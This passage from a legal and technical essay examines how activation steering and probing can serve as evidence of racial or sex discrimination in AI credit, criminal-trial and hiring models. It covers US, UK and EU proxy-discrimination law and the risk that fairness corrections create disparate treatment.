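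The problem can arise with much smaller pushes. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) construct a small network in which adding the average difference just once flips a decision by activating a unit that is inactive for every natural input. They also found that common interventions on real models often produce unnatural activations. They argue that whether this matters depends on the claim. It is a serious objection to the claim that the model uses race when it assesses real applicants, but no objection to the claim that someone could manipulate the model.

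An expert can tell the two versions of the lender's model apart by using a small push and recording the score as well as the decision. At strength 1, the white applicant's score falls from 6.35 to 6.25 in the 0.05g version and stays at 6.3 in the other. Tripathy and Buckmann's smallest push was 5 times the natural difference, so their best evidence at natural size is the name test, in which neither the approval rate nor the model's confidence changed significantly.

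As with erasure, the standard control is to push equally hard in random directions. Tripathy and Buckmann do not report such a test. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an experiment in which the same model, Gemma-3-12B, rated texts. Random pushes lowered its average rating in all 20 runs, while the real vectors of the same size raised it. If random pushes have a similar effect on Gemma's mortgage decisions, they could produce denials unrelated to race.

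Random pushes can have substantial effects in other models too. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, tested a direction meant to make a Qwen model less likely to tell users what they want to hear. It moved the model's score by 4.23. None of 320 random directions moved the score that much, but one in twenty moved it by at least 2.35, more than half as much. They explain that two pushes of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees, so they matched the directions by how much each changed the model's predictions on unrelated text.

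Even if the result passed a random-direction test, it could still have other explanations, such as increased caution. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, used steering to reduce stereotyping in a question-answering test. In one evaluation, 20.8% of 1,500 answers changed to "unknown", although the text contained the information needed to answer. Gemma had no "unknown" option, and the cautious answer to a mortgage application is to deny it. Steering that only made Gemma more cautious would therefore produce the lopsided pattern that Tripathy and Buckmann found.

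The answer letters are another possible source of error. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that pushes sometimes favoured a particular letter even after its meaning had changed. Those pushes were built from examples of the answers themselves, so the risk is probably smaller with a race vector. It would still be easy to rerun the mortgage test with A for deny and B for approve, but Tripathy and Buckmann don't report doing so.

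A lender can't dismiss every steering result by calling the activations unnatural, though. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built a detector for pushes that succeed only by driving parts of a network outside their normal range. In unmodified models, at most 0.2% of successful pushes along an average difference depended on such activity. They also found that how far the edited activations were from natural ones was a poor guide to whether a push had worked through an abnormal route. But their models had at most 7 billion parameters, their tasks involved grammar and pronouns, and their pushes went up to strength 5. Their detector also missed nearly all planted routes in which each unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was abnormal. The study therefore gives some support for relying on moderate pushes, but much less for relying on pushes of strength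 40.

### Smaller pushes in four kinds of decision

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, kept their pushes within a range that the model itself produces. They tested language models on simulated credit scoring, criminal trials, university admissions and medical questions. For each input they first removed any explicit mention of sex or race, or marked it as unknown. They then edited the activations in two steps:

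h′ = h₀ + λv

Here h₀ stands for the activations after erasure moves them to a neutral point, v is a vector for sex or race, and λ runs from −1 to 1. The researchers scaled v to match the spread of activations in a separate set of texts, leaving out the extremes. They then fitted a straight line to the results and used its slope as the bias score.

In the credit task, models assessed 1,000 customer profiles from a German dataset. A negative score means a model was more likely to rate men than women as bad risks. When the researchers simply stated the applicant's sex, Llama-3.1-8B scored −0.69 percentage points. Steering gave −5.11, and steering with a second vector from a different set of texts gave −4.82.

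These scores are on different scales. The score from stating the applicant's sex is the difference between women and men, while the steering score is the change for one unit of λ. The male and female ends are two units apart, so a steering score of −5.11 implies a difference of about 10 points between them.

The researchers' best reply to sceptics is a test of the models' outputs. They inserted first names into the same profiles, using US birth records to find the share of babies with each name who were girls. With names given almost exclusively to one sex, Llama's score was −4.26, much closer to the steering result than to the −0.69. In a finance model called Fin-Llama3, stating the applicant's sex suggested a bias against women (+1.10), but steering suggested a bias against men (−3.66), as did the name test (−1.84).

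This is much stronger evidence than the mortgage reversals, because ordinary inputs, with names like those of a bank's real customers, reproduced what the internal test had suggested. If a deployed system behaved the same way, some men would get worse ratings, even though a test that only switched the word "male" to "female" would have found almost nothing.

Llama's name result depended mostly on the most strongly male or female names. When the researchers included all names that were at least 90% male or female, its score shrank from −4.26 to −1.26. Qwen2.5-7B's score, by contrast, was slightly weaker with the most extreme names than with the broader set. The most extreme names may also differ from the others in the age, class or ancestry they suggest.

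Cyberey and colleagues also checked whether steering had disrupted the rest of the assessment. They calculated how much of the variation in each model's predictions came from other facts, such as credit history and length of employment. For the five most important facts, steering changed these shares by no more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, while inserting names changed them by up to 0.07. So steering doesn't seem to have disrupted the rest of the assessment. But the paper reports no control with random vectors of equal size, and the check can't show that v represents only sex. The researchers derived v from sentences that ChatGPT had written to express gender stereotypes, so v may also represent the personality traits in those sentences.

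They present the agreement between different vectors as a further sign of reliability. The two credit vectors for Llama had a cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Vectors that similar were bound to give similar results, so the second adds little independent evidence.

### When internal and output tests point in opposite directions

The criminal trial task is harder to interpret. A model read one sentence spoken by a hypothetical defendant, with no other evidence, and decided whether to convict. Cyberey and colleagues measured racial bias in four ways. They changed the sentence from mainstream white English to African American English, stated the defendant's race, and steered the model with two vectors, one from texts in the two dialects and one from texts about racial identity. In this table, a positive score means more convictions for Black defendants.

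| Model | Dialect changed | Race stated | Steering: dialect vector | Steering: identity vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

Depending on the test, an expert could testify that Saul-7B, a model for legal texts, is biased against Black defendants by 19.66 points or by 4.62 points, or that it favours them by 14.70 points. The two steering scores differ partly because their vectors came from different layers and had different scales.

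The researchers see the disagreement between the output tests as a weakness of output testing, since the steering scores at least share a sign. But in Llama, Ministral and Qwen, both output tests suggest fewer convictions for Black defendants and both steering tests suggest more. The researchers' possible explanation is that models often associate a sentence with a different group from the one in its label. Training against discrimination may also make models lenient when they see the word "black", and steering may avoid triggering this. Either could be true, but no one has checked the steering result for this task with ordinary inputs, as the name test did for credit scoring. Until ordinary inputs reproduce that result, an expert has no good reason to prefer it to the models' outputs on actual sentences.

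Steering doesn't always find bias. In the admissions and medical tasks, most models showed differences of less than 1 point with either method.

### A disposition to discriminate and discrimination against a person

A model can be disposed to reject people when its signal for race becomes strong enough, even if no application ever makes the signal that strong. A glass is likewise fragile even if nobody ever drops it. But discrimination against a person also requires that somebody received a worse decision.

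A claimant needs evidence about her own application. Suppose her expert shows that steering the model's activations at strength 40 turns the lender's approvals into denials. Nobody steered the activations when the lender processed her application. If the lender now resubmits it under a white name and the model rejects it again, the steering result does little to show that race made a difference to her. If approval rates are equal, she also lacks the disparity that a disparate impact claim requires.

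Her expert would do better to test her own application at natural strength. The expert could erase race from the model's activations, or move it to the white average, while leaving everything else unchanged, including the college and postcode, and see whether the decision changes. If it does, and the controls for such edits support the result, the claimant has evidence that the model used race in her case through a cue that the name swap didn't change.

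Equal averages don't rule out an individual claim. In the Gemma test, the model denied 12 applications with Black names while approving identical ones with white names. It did the reverse in 10 cases, so the totals were nearly equal. If the applicants had been real, any of those 12 would have had reason to complain, but they would still have needed repeat tests to show that race had made the difference.

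An auditor has to ask more broadly what the system might do with applicants and prompts that nobody has tested yet. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring models, warns that finding no significant differences between groups does not make a model neutral. Steering can help an auditor decide where to look next. In Cyberey and colleagues' credit study, the steering result gave them a reason to try stronger cues, which revealed unequal ratings. If an auditor finds a steering effect but can't reproduce it with realistic applications, she should report it as a sensitivity and not as discrimination.

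She also needs to decide in advance how much sensitivity is acceptable, since Cyberey and colleagues leave that threshold open. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that regulators could require vendors to show that injecting demographic vectors does not systematically change outcomes. Without a limit on strength and a comparison with random vectors, that test could fail models that treat every real applicant equally. (Whether audit rules call for internal tests at all is a separate matter.)

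A buyer, such as a bank choosing between two models, wants to know whether a model will still treat people equally once the buyer adds its own instructions and data and updates the model. Tripathy and Buckmann found that changes to a model's instructions, or a little extra training, can make its approvals unequal. Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests with real company descriptions showed that unequal treatment can arise without bad intent. Equal treatment by race is also weak evidence of equal treatment by other attributes. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that language models favoured female and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones, and that training to follow human preferences had shifted the models' internal representations in the same directions.

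If two models perform equally well and give equal outcomes, the buyer could reasonably prefer the one that reacts less to moderate, well-controlled pushes. But the buyer should put more weight on testing the finished system with realistic applications, and repeat those tests whenever it changes the prompt or the vendor updates the model.

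## Does representing race or sex count as classifying people by it?

Suppose the facts about the lender's model are no longer in dispute. The lender never gave the model anyone's race, but during training it learned to compute g, which is −1 when an applicant's postcode, bank and shopping resemble those of Black applicants and +1 otherwise. As before, the score is 3q + 0.5g and the pass mark is 6. The Black applicant who is suing has a q of 2 and a g of −1, so she scored 5.5. With a g of +1, she would have scored 6.5 and got the loan.

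The model's guesses are usually right. Among 5,000 Black and 5,000 white applicants, it assigns g = −1 to 4,500 Black applicants and 250 white applicants.

The parties can agree on all this and still disagree about whether the lender turned her down because of her race or because of something correlated with it. In the United States, the answer determines whether she can claim disparate treatment. In the UK and the EU, it determines whether the lender may defend itself by showing that the model serves a good purpose. Courts have not settled the question for variables that a model learns in training, so scholars argue from older cases about juries, swimming pools and electricity meters.

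### The formal answer in the United States

US courts usually ask whether a rule names race or sex, or whether someone adopted it to affect a particular group. Both tests favor the lender. Banks and colleagues, who describe a similar lender, think a model's "functional recreation of race" would probably not count as racial classification, because the Supreme Court defines that term so strictly.

They rely on Hernandez v. New York (1991), in which a prosecutor removed Latino candidates from a jury and explained that they spoke Spanish and might not accept the official interpreter's version of the testimony. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Four justices considered the explanation race-neutral, even though it might well remove Latino jurors disproportionately, because what mattered was the result the prosecutor intended. Justice O'Connor went further in a separate opinion, writing that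 however closely an explanation correlates with race, removing a juror raises no constitutional problem "unless it is based on race". On that reasoning, g does not count as race just because it correctly predicts the race of 92.5% of applicants.

Hernandez doesn't quite settle the lender's case. It interprets the Constitution, which binds governments, while the applicant would sue a private lender under a statute. The four justices also left open whether language could be so closely tied to ethnicity in some communities that courts should treat it as a surrogate for race. The prosecutor could explain how his criterion related to the trial, but the lender would struggle to say what g measures, other than how much an applicant's life resembles those of Black applicants.

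Some US judges have been willing to look beyond the trait a rule names. In McWright v. Alexander (1992), an appeals court discussed a rule against wheelchair users as a possible case of "constructive" disparate treatment of disabled people. In its 2023 ruling against race-based university admissions, the Supreme Court wrote that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". But the Court was warning universities not to evade its ruling, and evasion requires intent. Fagan reads the case that way in *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, explaining that a decision-maker may still use a neutral variable that correlates with race, as long as it doesn't intend to exclude a racial group.

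Under the formal view, the answer therefore depends heavily on whether a person or the training process created the variable. A court would readily call it disparate treatment if an employee deliberately fed an estimate of applicants' race into the credit score. But if training produces an equally accurate estimate inside the model that lowers the same people's scores by the same amount, the formal view treats the result as neutral.

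There is a respectable reason for this distinction. Disparate treatment holds people responsible for their choices, and disparate impact is supposed to deal with unequal results that nobody chose. That reasoning is less comforting in lending, where the federal government now maintains that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover disparate impact at all. Banks and colleagues also point out that when a model relies on proxies, no human considers race, whereas a person who picks a different model to reduce the disparity does. (Whether that makes the correction unlawful is a separate dispute.)

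Lenders' own practice is more cautious than the formal view requires. Sharma (2026) writes in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that compliance teams already look for inputs that act as proxies and usually remove them to reduce the risk of a disparate treatment claim. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lender, but gives his own views. He cites interviews in which practitioners described keeping green, yellow and red lists of variables and complained that regulators had given them no "concrete, crispy, guidance". They still accept credit scores, which clearly differ between demographic groups. A review that checks inputs one at a time could also approve postcode, bank and shopping habits but miss g, which exists only once the model combines them.

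### When does a stand-in count as the real thing?

Critics of the formal view want courts to consider what a variable does instead of its name or who chose it. In an influential 2020 version of this approach, the law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz define a variable as a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it is associated with the protected attribute. Suppose the law forbids an insurer to use genetic information, but the insurer's model uses membership in a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership predicts claims only because it indicates who is likely to have the gene.

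Fagan gives an example from lending, where the law also protects marital status. A bank's model predicts default entirely from whether applicants have changed their surname and how many joint accounts they hold. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, both variables lose all their predictive power, because they had been useful only as signs of divorce.

The applicant's expert could run the same check on g by adding people's actual race to a model of loan repayment and seeing whether g still helps. It probably would. In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, Hellman (2025) objects to this test using the example of a bank whose algorithm relies on postcodes, though no one intends to exclude Black borrowers. Postcodes reflect wealth and income as well as race, so they would still predict repayment among people of the same race. Redlining by algorithm, the example of proxy discrimination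 most people think of first, would therefore pass Prince and Schwarcz's test.

Sharma makes a different objection, that the result depends on what the model predicts, so a feature could be a proxy in one model and not in another. This seems true to me but not a problem, since a postcode can stand in for race in one decision and for delivery distance in another.

The test also gives a clearer answer when a model learned from the past decisions of prejudiced loan officers, because g would then predict those decisions by identifying the people the officers marked down.

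The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson argues that a feature is a proxy when past discrimination explains why it picks out the people it does. Postcodes in a segregated city qualify, and so would g. The Facebook group would not, because people with a genetic disease would seek each other out even if society had always treated them well.

Hellman thinks each of these accounts, along with the US focus on intention, captures one way people use the word "proxy", and she sees no way to choose between them as descriptions. She suggests asking when the law should treat a stand-in as if it were the attribute itself, and says the answer depends on two older disputes.

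One dispute is about what "because" means. A manager might sincerely ignore race but unconsciously rate a Black candidate's qualifications lower. He has discriminated by race if discrimination depends on what caused his decision, but not if it depends on his own reasons. Software has no reasons of its own in the ordinary sense, so if reasons are what matter, a model would almost never discriminate by proxy unless someone told it to. Hellman prefers the causal reading, but leaves open whether some processes inside a model are similar enough to acting for a reason. A representation of race that lowers a score would be an obvious candidate.

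The other dispute is about why the law protects race and sex. Hellman argues that treating people differently by race or sex is especially likely to demean them. She concludes that a hiring model that marks down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, should be treated as if it marked down women, because excluding those graduates expresses much the same thing as excluding women. She finds postcodes a closer case, but thinks using them should perhaps be treated like using race because people know the history of redlining. Her view is harder to apply to g, because a pattern of activations means nothing to anyone until an expert interprets it. Hellman doesn't say whether a court should judge the pattern itself or the expert's description of it.

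In *Learning to Discriminate*, Davies and Douglas (2020) discuss criminal sentencing tools that learn a "perfect proxy", a combination of variables so informative that adding race would change nobody's risk classification. They say that whether such a tool treats people unfavourably "on the basis of race" depends on what the phrase means. It could mean that the concept of race plays a part in the process that leads to the treatment, or that a person's actual race does. They observe that a tool with a perfect proxy need not involve the concept of race.

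Evidence from inside a model could show that its processing involves something like the concept of race. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments, an edit based on race directions from unrelated scenarios also shrank the gap between candidates from historically Black and mostly white universities. A pattern that responds to both names and universities behaves more like a concept of race than a postcode does. The lender's g, which combines three facts about where people live, bank and shop, is a weaker example. Even a general pattern might represent class or culture rather than race.

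### Swisher's limit on what decisions reveal

In *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* (2026), Swisher proposes judging a system by how much its classifications reveal about people's race, sex or other protected characteristics. He calls whether a decision-maker "used" such a characteristic "the wrong question". Lawmakers would set a limit, and any system above it would be presumed discriminatory, regardless of its inputs or anyone's intent.

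His measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) × log₂[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

X is race, Y is the model's output, and the sum covers every combination of their values. With two groups of equal size and a yes-or-no output, the result ranges from 0 bits, when knowing the output doesn't help predict race, to 1 bit, when race can be determined from the output with certainty.

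In Swisher's example, a hiring model recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. White applicants who were recommended and Black applicants who were not each make up 0.40 of all applicants, and the other two combinations make up 0.10 each. If race and recommendation were unrelated, each combination would make up 0.25. The two larger combinations contribute 0.40 × log₂(0.40/0.25), or about 0.271 each, and the two smaller ones contribute 0.10 × log₂(0.10/0.25), or about −0.132 each. The sum is about 0.278 bits, well above the limit of 0.1 that Swisher suggests as an illustration.

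These numbers are all calculated from the model's decisions, not its activations, so a positive probe result doesn't show whether a model would exceed Swisher's limit. Exceeding the limit doesn't show that a model represents race, either. If 80% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants had a q of at least 2, the 3q model would reproduce his figures exactly without using g. Conversely, Datta and colleagues' bank reverses its rule for Black postcodes so that both groups receive the same number of offers. It would score 0 even though race affects every decision.

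For yes-or-no decisions, the test is close to the first step of a disparate impact claim, because mutual information is zero exactly when the groups have the same pass rate. In Swisher's example, the Black pass rate is 25% of the white one, which is below the traditional 80% guideline. The two measures can still disagree, as these figures for groups of equal size show.

| White pass rate | Black pass rate | Black rate as a share of white rate | Mutual information |
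|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 25% | 0.278 bits |
| 68% | 32% | 47% | 0.096 bits |
| 60% | 45% | 75% | 0.016 bits |
| 100% | 81% | 81% | 0.102 bits |

A limit of 0.1 bits would allow a tool to pass 68% of white applicants and 32% of Black applicants, a disparity that clearly fails the 80% guideline. Yet it would flag a tool that passes all white applicants and 81% of Black applicants, because every rejected applicant would be Black. A legislature that wanted to catch ordinary disparities would need a much lower limit.

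Group sizes matter too. Suppose the pass rates are again 80% and 20%, but only 50 of 1,000 applicants are Black. Mutual information falls to about 0.056 bits, below the limit, because there was little uncertainty about race to begin with. To correct for this, Swisher suggests dividing mutual information by the initial uncertainty about the protected characteristic. That gives about 20%, above his alternative limit of 10%. Whether the rule protects small minorities would therefore depend on which version is used.

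Swisher's proposal differs from disparate impact more in its legal consequences than in what it measures. Under it, a claimant would not have to identify the practice that caused the disparity. A company above the limit would have to show a "compelling interest" and prove that no less discriminatory design would serve that interest, which is harder than showing business necessity. Fagan would instead require the tool with the least "proxy power" among those that predict equally well, leaving claimants to find the better tool. Swisher's limit would need legislation, so it can't help the applicant now.

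### Direct discrimination without a bad motive

In the UK and the EU, the applicant could claim direct discrimination without proving that anyone wanted to disadvantage Black people. The leading British case is James v Eastleigh Borough Council (1990). Mr and Mrs James, both 61, went to a council swimming pool that was free for people who had reached state pension age. That age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so Mr James had to pay and his wife didn't. The council had meant to help pensioners, but the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, found direct sex discrimination because Mr James would have swum free but for his sex.

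Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, conclude that a company cannot avoid liability in the UK just by deleting a protected attribute. They also explain that UK law doesn't generally forbid a decision-maker from knowing or considering the attribute. Direct discrimination requires that the claimant was treated less favourably because of it, so a model that encodes race but doesn't use it doesn't discriminate directly.

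*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth, Binns and Adams-Prassl, 2024) sets out when a model might discriminate directly through a proxy. It calls a criterion inherently discriminatory if it is "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic. Pregnancy is the standard example. The EU's Court of Justice held in Dekker (1990) that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination. To win on this basis, a claimant must show that the criterion has such a link and that it significantly influenced her treatment, though it need not have been the main cause.

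The expert has strong evidence that g influenced the decision, because changing g would have changed the outcome, but even that is not quite conclusive. Weerts and colleagues describe a woman whose manager dismissed her after their relationship ended. She argued that she would not have been dismissed but for her sex. She lost because the tribunal found that the breakdown of the relationship was the reason for her dismissal and that her sex was only part of the background. The lender could try a similar argument, but g is hard to describe as background when the model subtracts points for it.

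### Could a learned variable be inextricably linked to race?

UK courts require an "exact correspondence" between the criterion and the characteristic. Weerts and colleagues explain that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the characteristic, though some people with the characteristic may be unaffected. The swimming pool's rule met this test because everyone it disadvantaged was a man aged 60 to 64, even though older men swam free.

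The lender's g fails this test because 250 of the 4,750 people with a g of −1 are white. The mismatch would be much worse for a lender with few Black applicants. If 300 of 10,000 applicants were Black and the model had the same error rates, 270 Black applicants and 485 white ones would have a g of −1. The same internal variable can therefore match race closely in one market and poorly in another.

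The applicant might have a stronger case if she narrowed her claim. Suppose g could take any value between −1 and 1, and every applicant below −0.9 were Black. Those applicants could compare themselves to the men aged 60 to 64. Sharma's method looks for such regions by searching a feature's range for where one group's share is highest.

An average measure of how much a field reveals about sex can hide individual values that reveal it almost completely. Weerts and colleagues give an example from US census data, in which the label "husband" applied to 19,715 men and one woman. The mutual information between sex and the whole relationship field was only 0.271, on a scale from 0 to 1, because other labels, such as "own child", revealed much less.

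A search for pockets that contain only one race will also find coincidences. All 23 people from Laos in the same dataset belonged to the category "Asian-Pac-Islander". Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would find an inextricable link there, because the number is so small and nothing suggests that these people would have come from somewhere else if their race had been different. An expert who finds a region of g that contains only Black applicants should check it on applicants she didn't use to find it.

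EU law may be more flexible. In WABE (2021), the Court of Justice considered workplace bans on religious and political symbols. It held that banning only conspicuous, large signs could be direct religious discrimination, even though some people wear such signs for political reasons. But in Jyske Finans (2017), where a Danish lender had asked a customer born in Bosnia for extra proof of identity, the Court held that country of birth is not inextricably linked to ethnic origin. It said that ethnic origin depends on "a whole number of factors". The applicant could try to use that reasoning, because g combines several factors and the Danish lender used only one.

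Weerts and colleagues infer from the cases that the criterion must apply to the person because of the characteristic, and that a statistical link is not enough. For example, a same-sex couple in a country without same-sex marriage would be married but for their sexual orientation. They acknowledge that no court has stated this requirement. If they are right, the applicant would have to show that she would have had a g of +1 but for her race. That may be difficult, because income also affects where people live, bank and shop. Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, notes that EU case law has not settled whether a link must be nearly perfect or an overlap of 80% or 90% is enough.

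A learned variable is more likely to meet the test for sex. Suppose a hiring model develops an internal pattern that responds to the names of girls' schools and lowers the score. Kelly-Lyth argues that marking an applicant down for attending such a school is direct discrimination, and the argument doesn't seem to depend on whether the school's name has its own input field. Several facts together can also form a link to sex. If a boys' school began admitting girls in a particular year, only men can meet a requirement to have attended it before then. A network could learn that combination without anyone noticing, and looking inside the network might be the easiest way to find out.

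### When race is the reason

Direct discrimination can also occur without an inextricable link, if the protected characteristic was the decision-maker's reason, consciously or not. In CHEZ (2015), a far-reaching example from the Court of Justice, a Bulgarian electricity company had mounted its meters six or seven metres up, where residents could hardly read them, in a mostly Roma district, but under two metres up elsewhere. The company said people in the district tampered with meters. A shopkeeper there who was not Roma herself complained of ethnic discrimination.

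The Court held that she could bring the claim. The Bulgarian court had to decide whether the company had introduced or kept the practice for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most of the district's residents. If so, the practice would be direct discrimination, even though the district did not correspond exactly to an ethnic group. By the same reasoning, the 250 white applicants with a g of −1 would not defeat a claim against the lender, and might have claims of their own.

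But nobody at the lender chose g, whereas somebody at the electricity company had reasons for raising the meters. Kelly-Lyth, Adams-Prassl and Binns argue that the law should treat some models as it treats people with unconscious bias. If a model learned to prefer one group's traits because prejudiced people made the decisions in its training data, they consider the result direct discrimination. On that view, the applicant's case is stronger if the model learned g by imitating loan officers than if it learned g from records of who repaid. Kelly-Lyth points out that experts can examine training data in a way that they can't examine a manager's mind. Weerts and colleagues, writing a year later, are more cautious. They say judges have decided cases about unconscious human bias intuitively, without developing a test that could be applied to a machine.

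Other scholars distinguish direct from indirect discrimination differently. Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, say that direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person adversely and regards the protected characteristic as a factor in favour of doing so. A lender that knows nothing about g doesn't regard race as a factor in anything. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) likewise says that accidental discrimination by proxy is usually indirect, meaning that a neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage.

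*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) applies UK law to another quantity that a model computes, its uncertainty about a prediction. This uncertainty can be higher for some groups than for others. The paper accepts in principle that relying on a sufficiently close proxy can be direct discrimination, but concludes that the link between uncertainty and any protected characteristic is too loose. The lender's g is a much closer proxy, so that conclusion doesn't apply to it.

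### Why the label matters so much

If the discrimination is indirect, the lender can defend its model as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim, arguing that g helps predict who will repay. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker thinks accurate algorithms will often pass this test. Kelly-Lyth does not think accuracy is enough. If biased managers decide promotions, for example, a model that accurately predicts who will be promoted may just be predicting their bias. Either way, the parties would argue about how well the model works and whether a less discriminatory one is available.

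Decision-makers generally cannot justify direct discrimination, apart from narrow exceptions such as genuine occupational requirements, although they may be able to justify it when it is based on age. In Test-Achats (2011), the Court of Justice ruled out different insurance premiums for men and women even though sex helps to predict claims. A lender that had directly discriminated by race could not escape liability by proving that g made its model more accurate.

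This makes direct discrimination attractive to claimants, but it may also make judges reluctant to extend it. If a strong statistical association were enough to establish an inextricable link, a lender could be liable for relying on almost any variable that differs sharply between racial groups, with no chance to explain why it needed the variable. Requiring proof of influence as well as a link would protect lenders whose models merely encode race, but not those whose models put even modest weight on a useful predictor that tracks race closely.

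Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect* (2025), argue that it is a mistake to choose between direct and indirect discrimination, because important cases of algorithmic discrimination by proxy belong to a third category. They call it "non-direct discrimination" and include some cases of implicit bias in it. The lender's case shows the appeal of this idea. Nobody adopted a rule about race, yet the model lowers people's scores for resembling Black applicants, which goes beyond applying a neutral standard that one group happens to meet less often.

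However, UK and EU legislation provides different defences for direct and indirect discrimination and includes no third kind. Legislators who added one would have to decide whether a lender could justify it. Until they add one, an applicant in the UK would be wise to plead both existing kinds, using g to support the direct claim and the difference in approval rates to support the indirect one.

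## Can correcting bias become evidence of disparate treatment?

It can, at least in the United States. An employer that finds a racial gap in its screening software may retrain the model to select every group at the same rate. The model may then learn to recognise race more reliably and score people differently because of their race. A rejected applicant could offer the model's internal representation of race as evidence of a race-conscious decision. She would also have proof that people at the company set out to change the results for racial groups, which Derek Mobley lacked when he sued Workday.

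Suppose the employer's model computes 3q, like the version of the lender's model that ignores race, and the employer interviews anyone who scores at least 6. If q is again spread evenly over 1, 2 and 3 for white applicants and 0, 1 and 2 for Black applicants, two thirds of white applicants and one third of Black applicants get interviews. The only pass marks that close the gap are those that everybody passes or everybody fails. To select both groups at the same rate otherwise, the model has to use g (+1 for white applicants, −1 for Black applicants). With a score of 3q − 1.5g, one third of each group passes. But among applicants with q = 2, white applicants now score 4.5 and fail, while Black applicants score 7.5 and pass.

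### How networks reach equal rates

Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, tested whether real networks do something similar. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels such as "smiling", "young" and "male". From nine of these labels they formed 72 pairs. In each pair, a network learned to predict one label while a penalty discouraged it from saying "yes" more often for one of the two groups that the other label defined. The penalty was:

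R = (average output for group 1 − average output for group 0)²

Each output lies between 0 and 1. Training minimised the network's prediction error plus λR, so a larger λ put more weight on equal rates. For each pair, the researchers trained networks at 12 values of λ, froze their weights, and trained a linear probe to predict the protected label from the last layer.

In 71 of the 72 pairs, the probe tended to become more accurate as λ increased, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the network predicted "attractive" and sex was the protected attribute, the probe's accuracy rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%. The same pattern appeared when the researchers dropped the penalty and instead changed some training labels to even out the groups.

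The increase is more informative than the 98%. A probe was already right about 90% of the time on the network without a penalty, so high accuracy alone would not reveal that anyone had corrected the model. The increase doesn't prove use either. To investigate use, Lohaus and colleagues built a network with two outputs, or "heads". One head, f, predicted the target, and the other, g, predicted the protected attribute. They then combined the two:

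F = f + a₁g + a₂

a₁ sets how far a person's apparent group moves the score, and a₂ moves everyone's score by the same amount. In the employer's model, f is 3q, a₁ is −1.5 and a₂ is 0. Both heads are weighted sums of the same activations, so the researchers could add their weights to get a single head. The merged network has the same layout as an ordinary one, with no separate step that looks up anyone's sex.

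Next they chose a₁ and a₂ to copy the decisions of each penalised network. For "attractive", the copy disagreed with the original about as often as a second penalised network trained from a different random start did. They also recovered the decisions of an unpenalised network by removing the group prediction from a penalised network's score, which worked about as well as retraining.

The researchers used the copy to test whose decision would change with apparent sex. They replaced each person's g with the median g of the other sex and left f unchanged. In the networks closest to equal rates, replacing g changed the decision for up to 30% of people, compared with about 7% when they instead retrained from a different random start. With the changed labels and a smaller network, replacing g changed the decision for as many as 35%. For "smiling", where the penalty had narrowed the gap only from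 15 points to 10, few decisions changed, and the researchers could not tell whether sex was affecting the decisions.

The researchers swapped g in the copy rather than in the penalised network, which is a weakness because two models can make the same decisions in different ways. Intervening on the original network's activations would give stronger evidence. Faces also show sex more openly than CVs or loan files do. Lohaus and colleagues claim only that some methods have this effect on some datasets.

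However, a 2018 proof by Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley gives a reason to expect it elsewhere. They showed that the most accurate classifier within a given limit on the gap uses a different cut-off for each group. Training that rewards both accuracy and equal rates therefore pushes a network towards separate cut-offs if the network can distinguish the groups.

The same penalty can also reduce a model's use of race. Suppose white and Black applicants are equally qualified, and the gap exists only because the model computes 3q + 0.5g. Then the easiest way to equalise the rates is to reduce the weight on g to zero. An expert who examines a corrected model should therefore report whether race raises or lowers a person's score, and how that compares with the model before the correction.

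### The law a rejected applicant would invoke

The white applicant with q = 2 would probably begin with Ricci v. DeStefano (2009). As Bent (2020) recounts in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, the city of New Haven held exams to decide which firefighters to promote, and many candidates studied for months. All ten people eligible for the eight lieutenant vacancies were white, as were seven of the nine eligible for captain. The city feared a disparate impact claim and discarded the results.

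The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, even if the city meant well, because the city had acted "solely because the higher scoring candidates were white". An employer can justify such a decision only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The gap in scores alone did not meet that standard, because the city also had to consider whether it could have defended the exams as job-related.

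Ricci makes intent much easier to prove than it was for Mobley. Bent argues that when a person instructs a computer to satisfy a constraint about race, the instruction establishes intent, even if a computer can have none. The applicant could therefore use the training code to show intent and the internal tests to show how the instruction affected her score.
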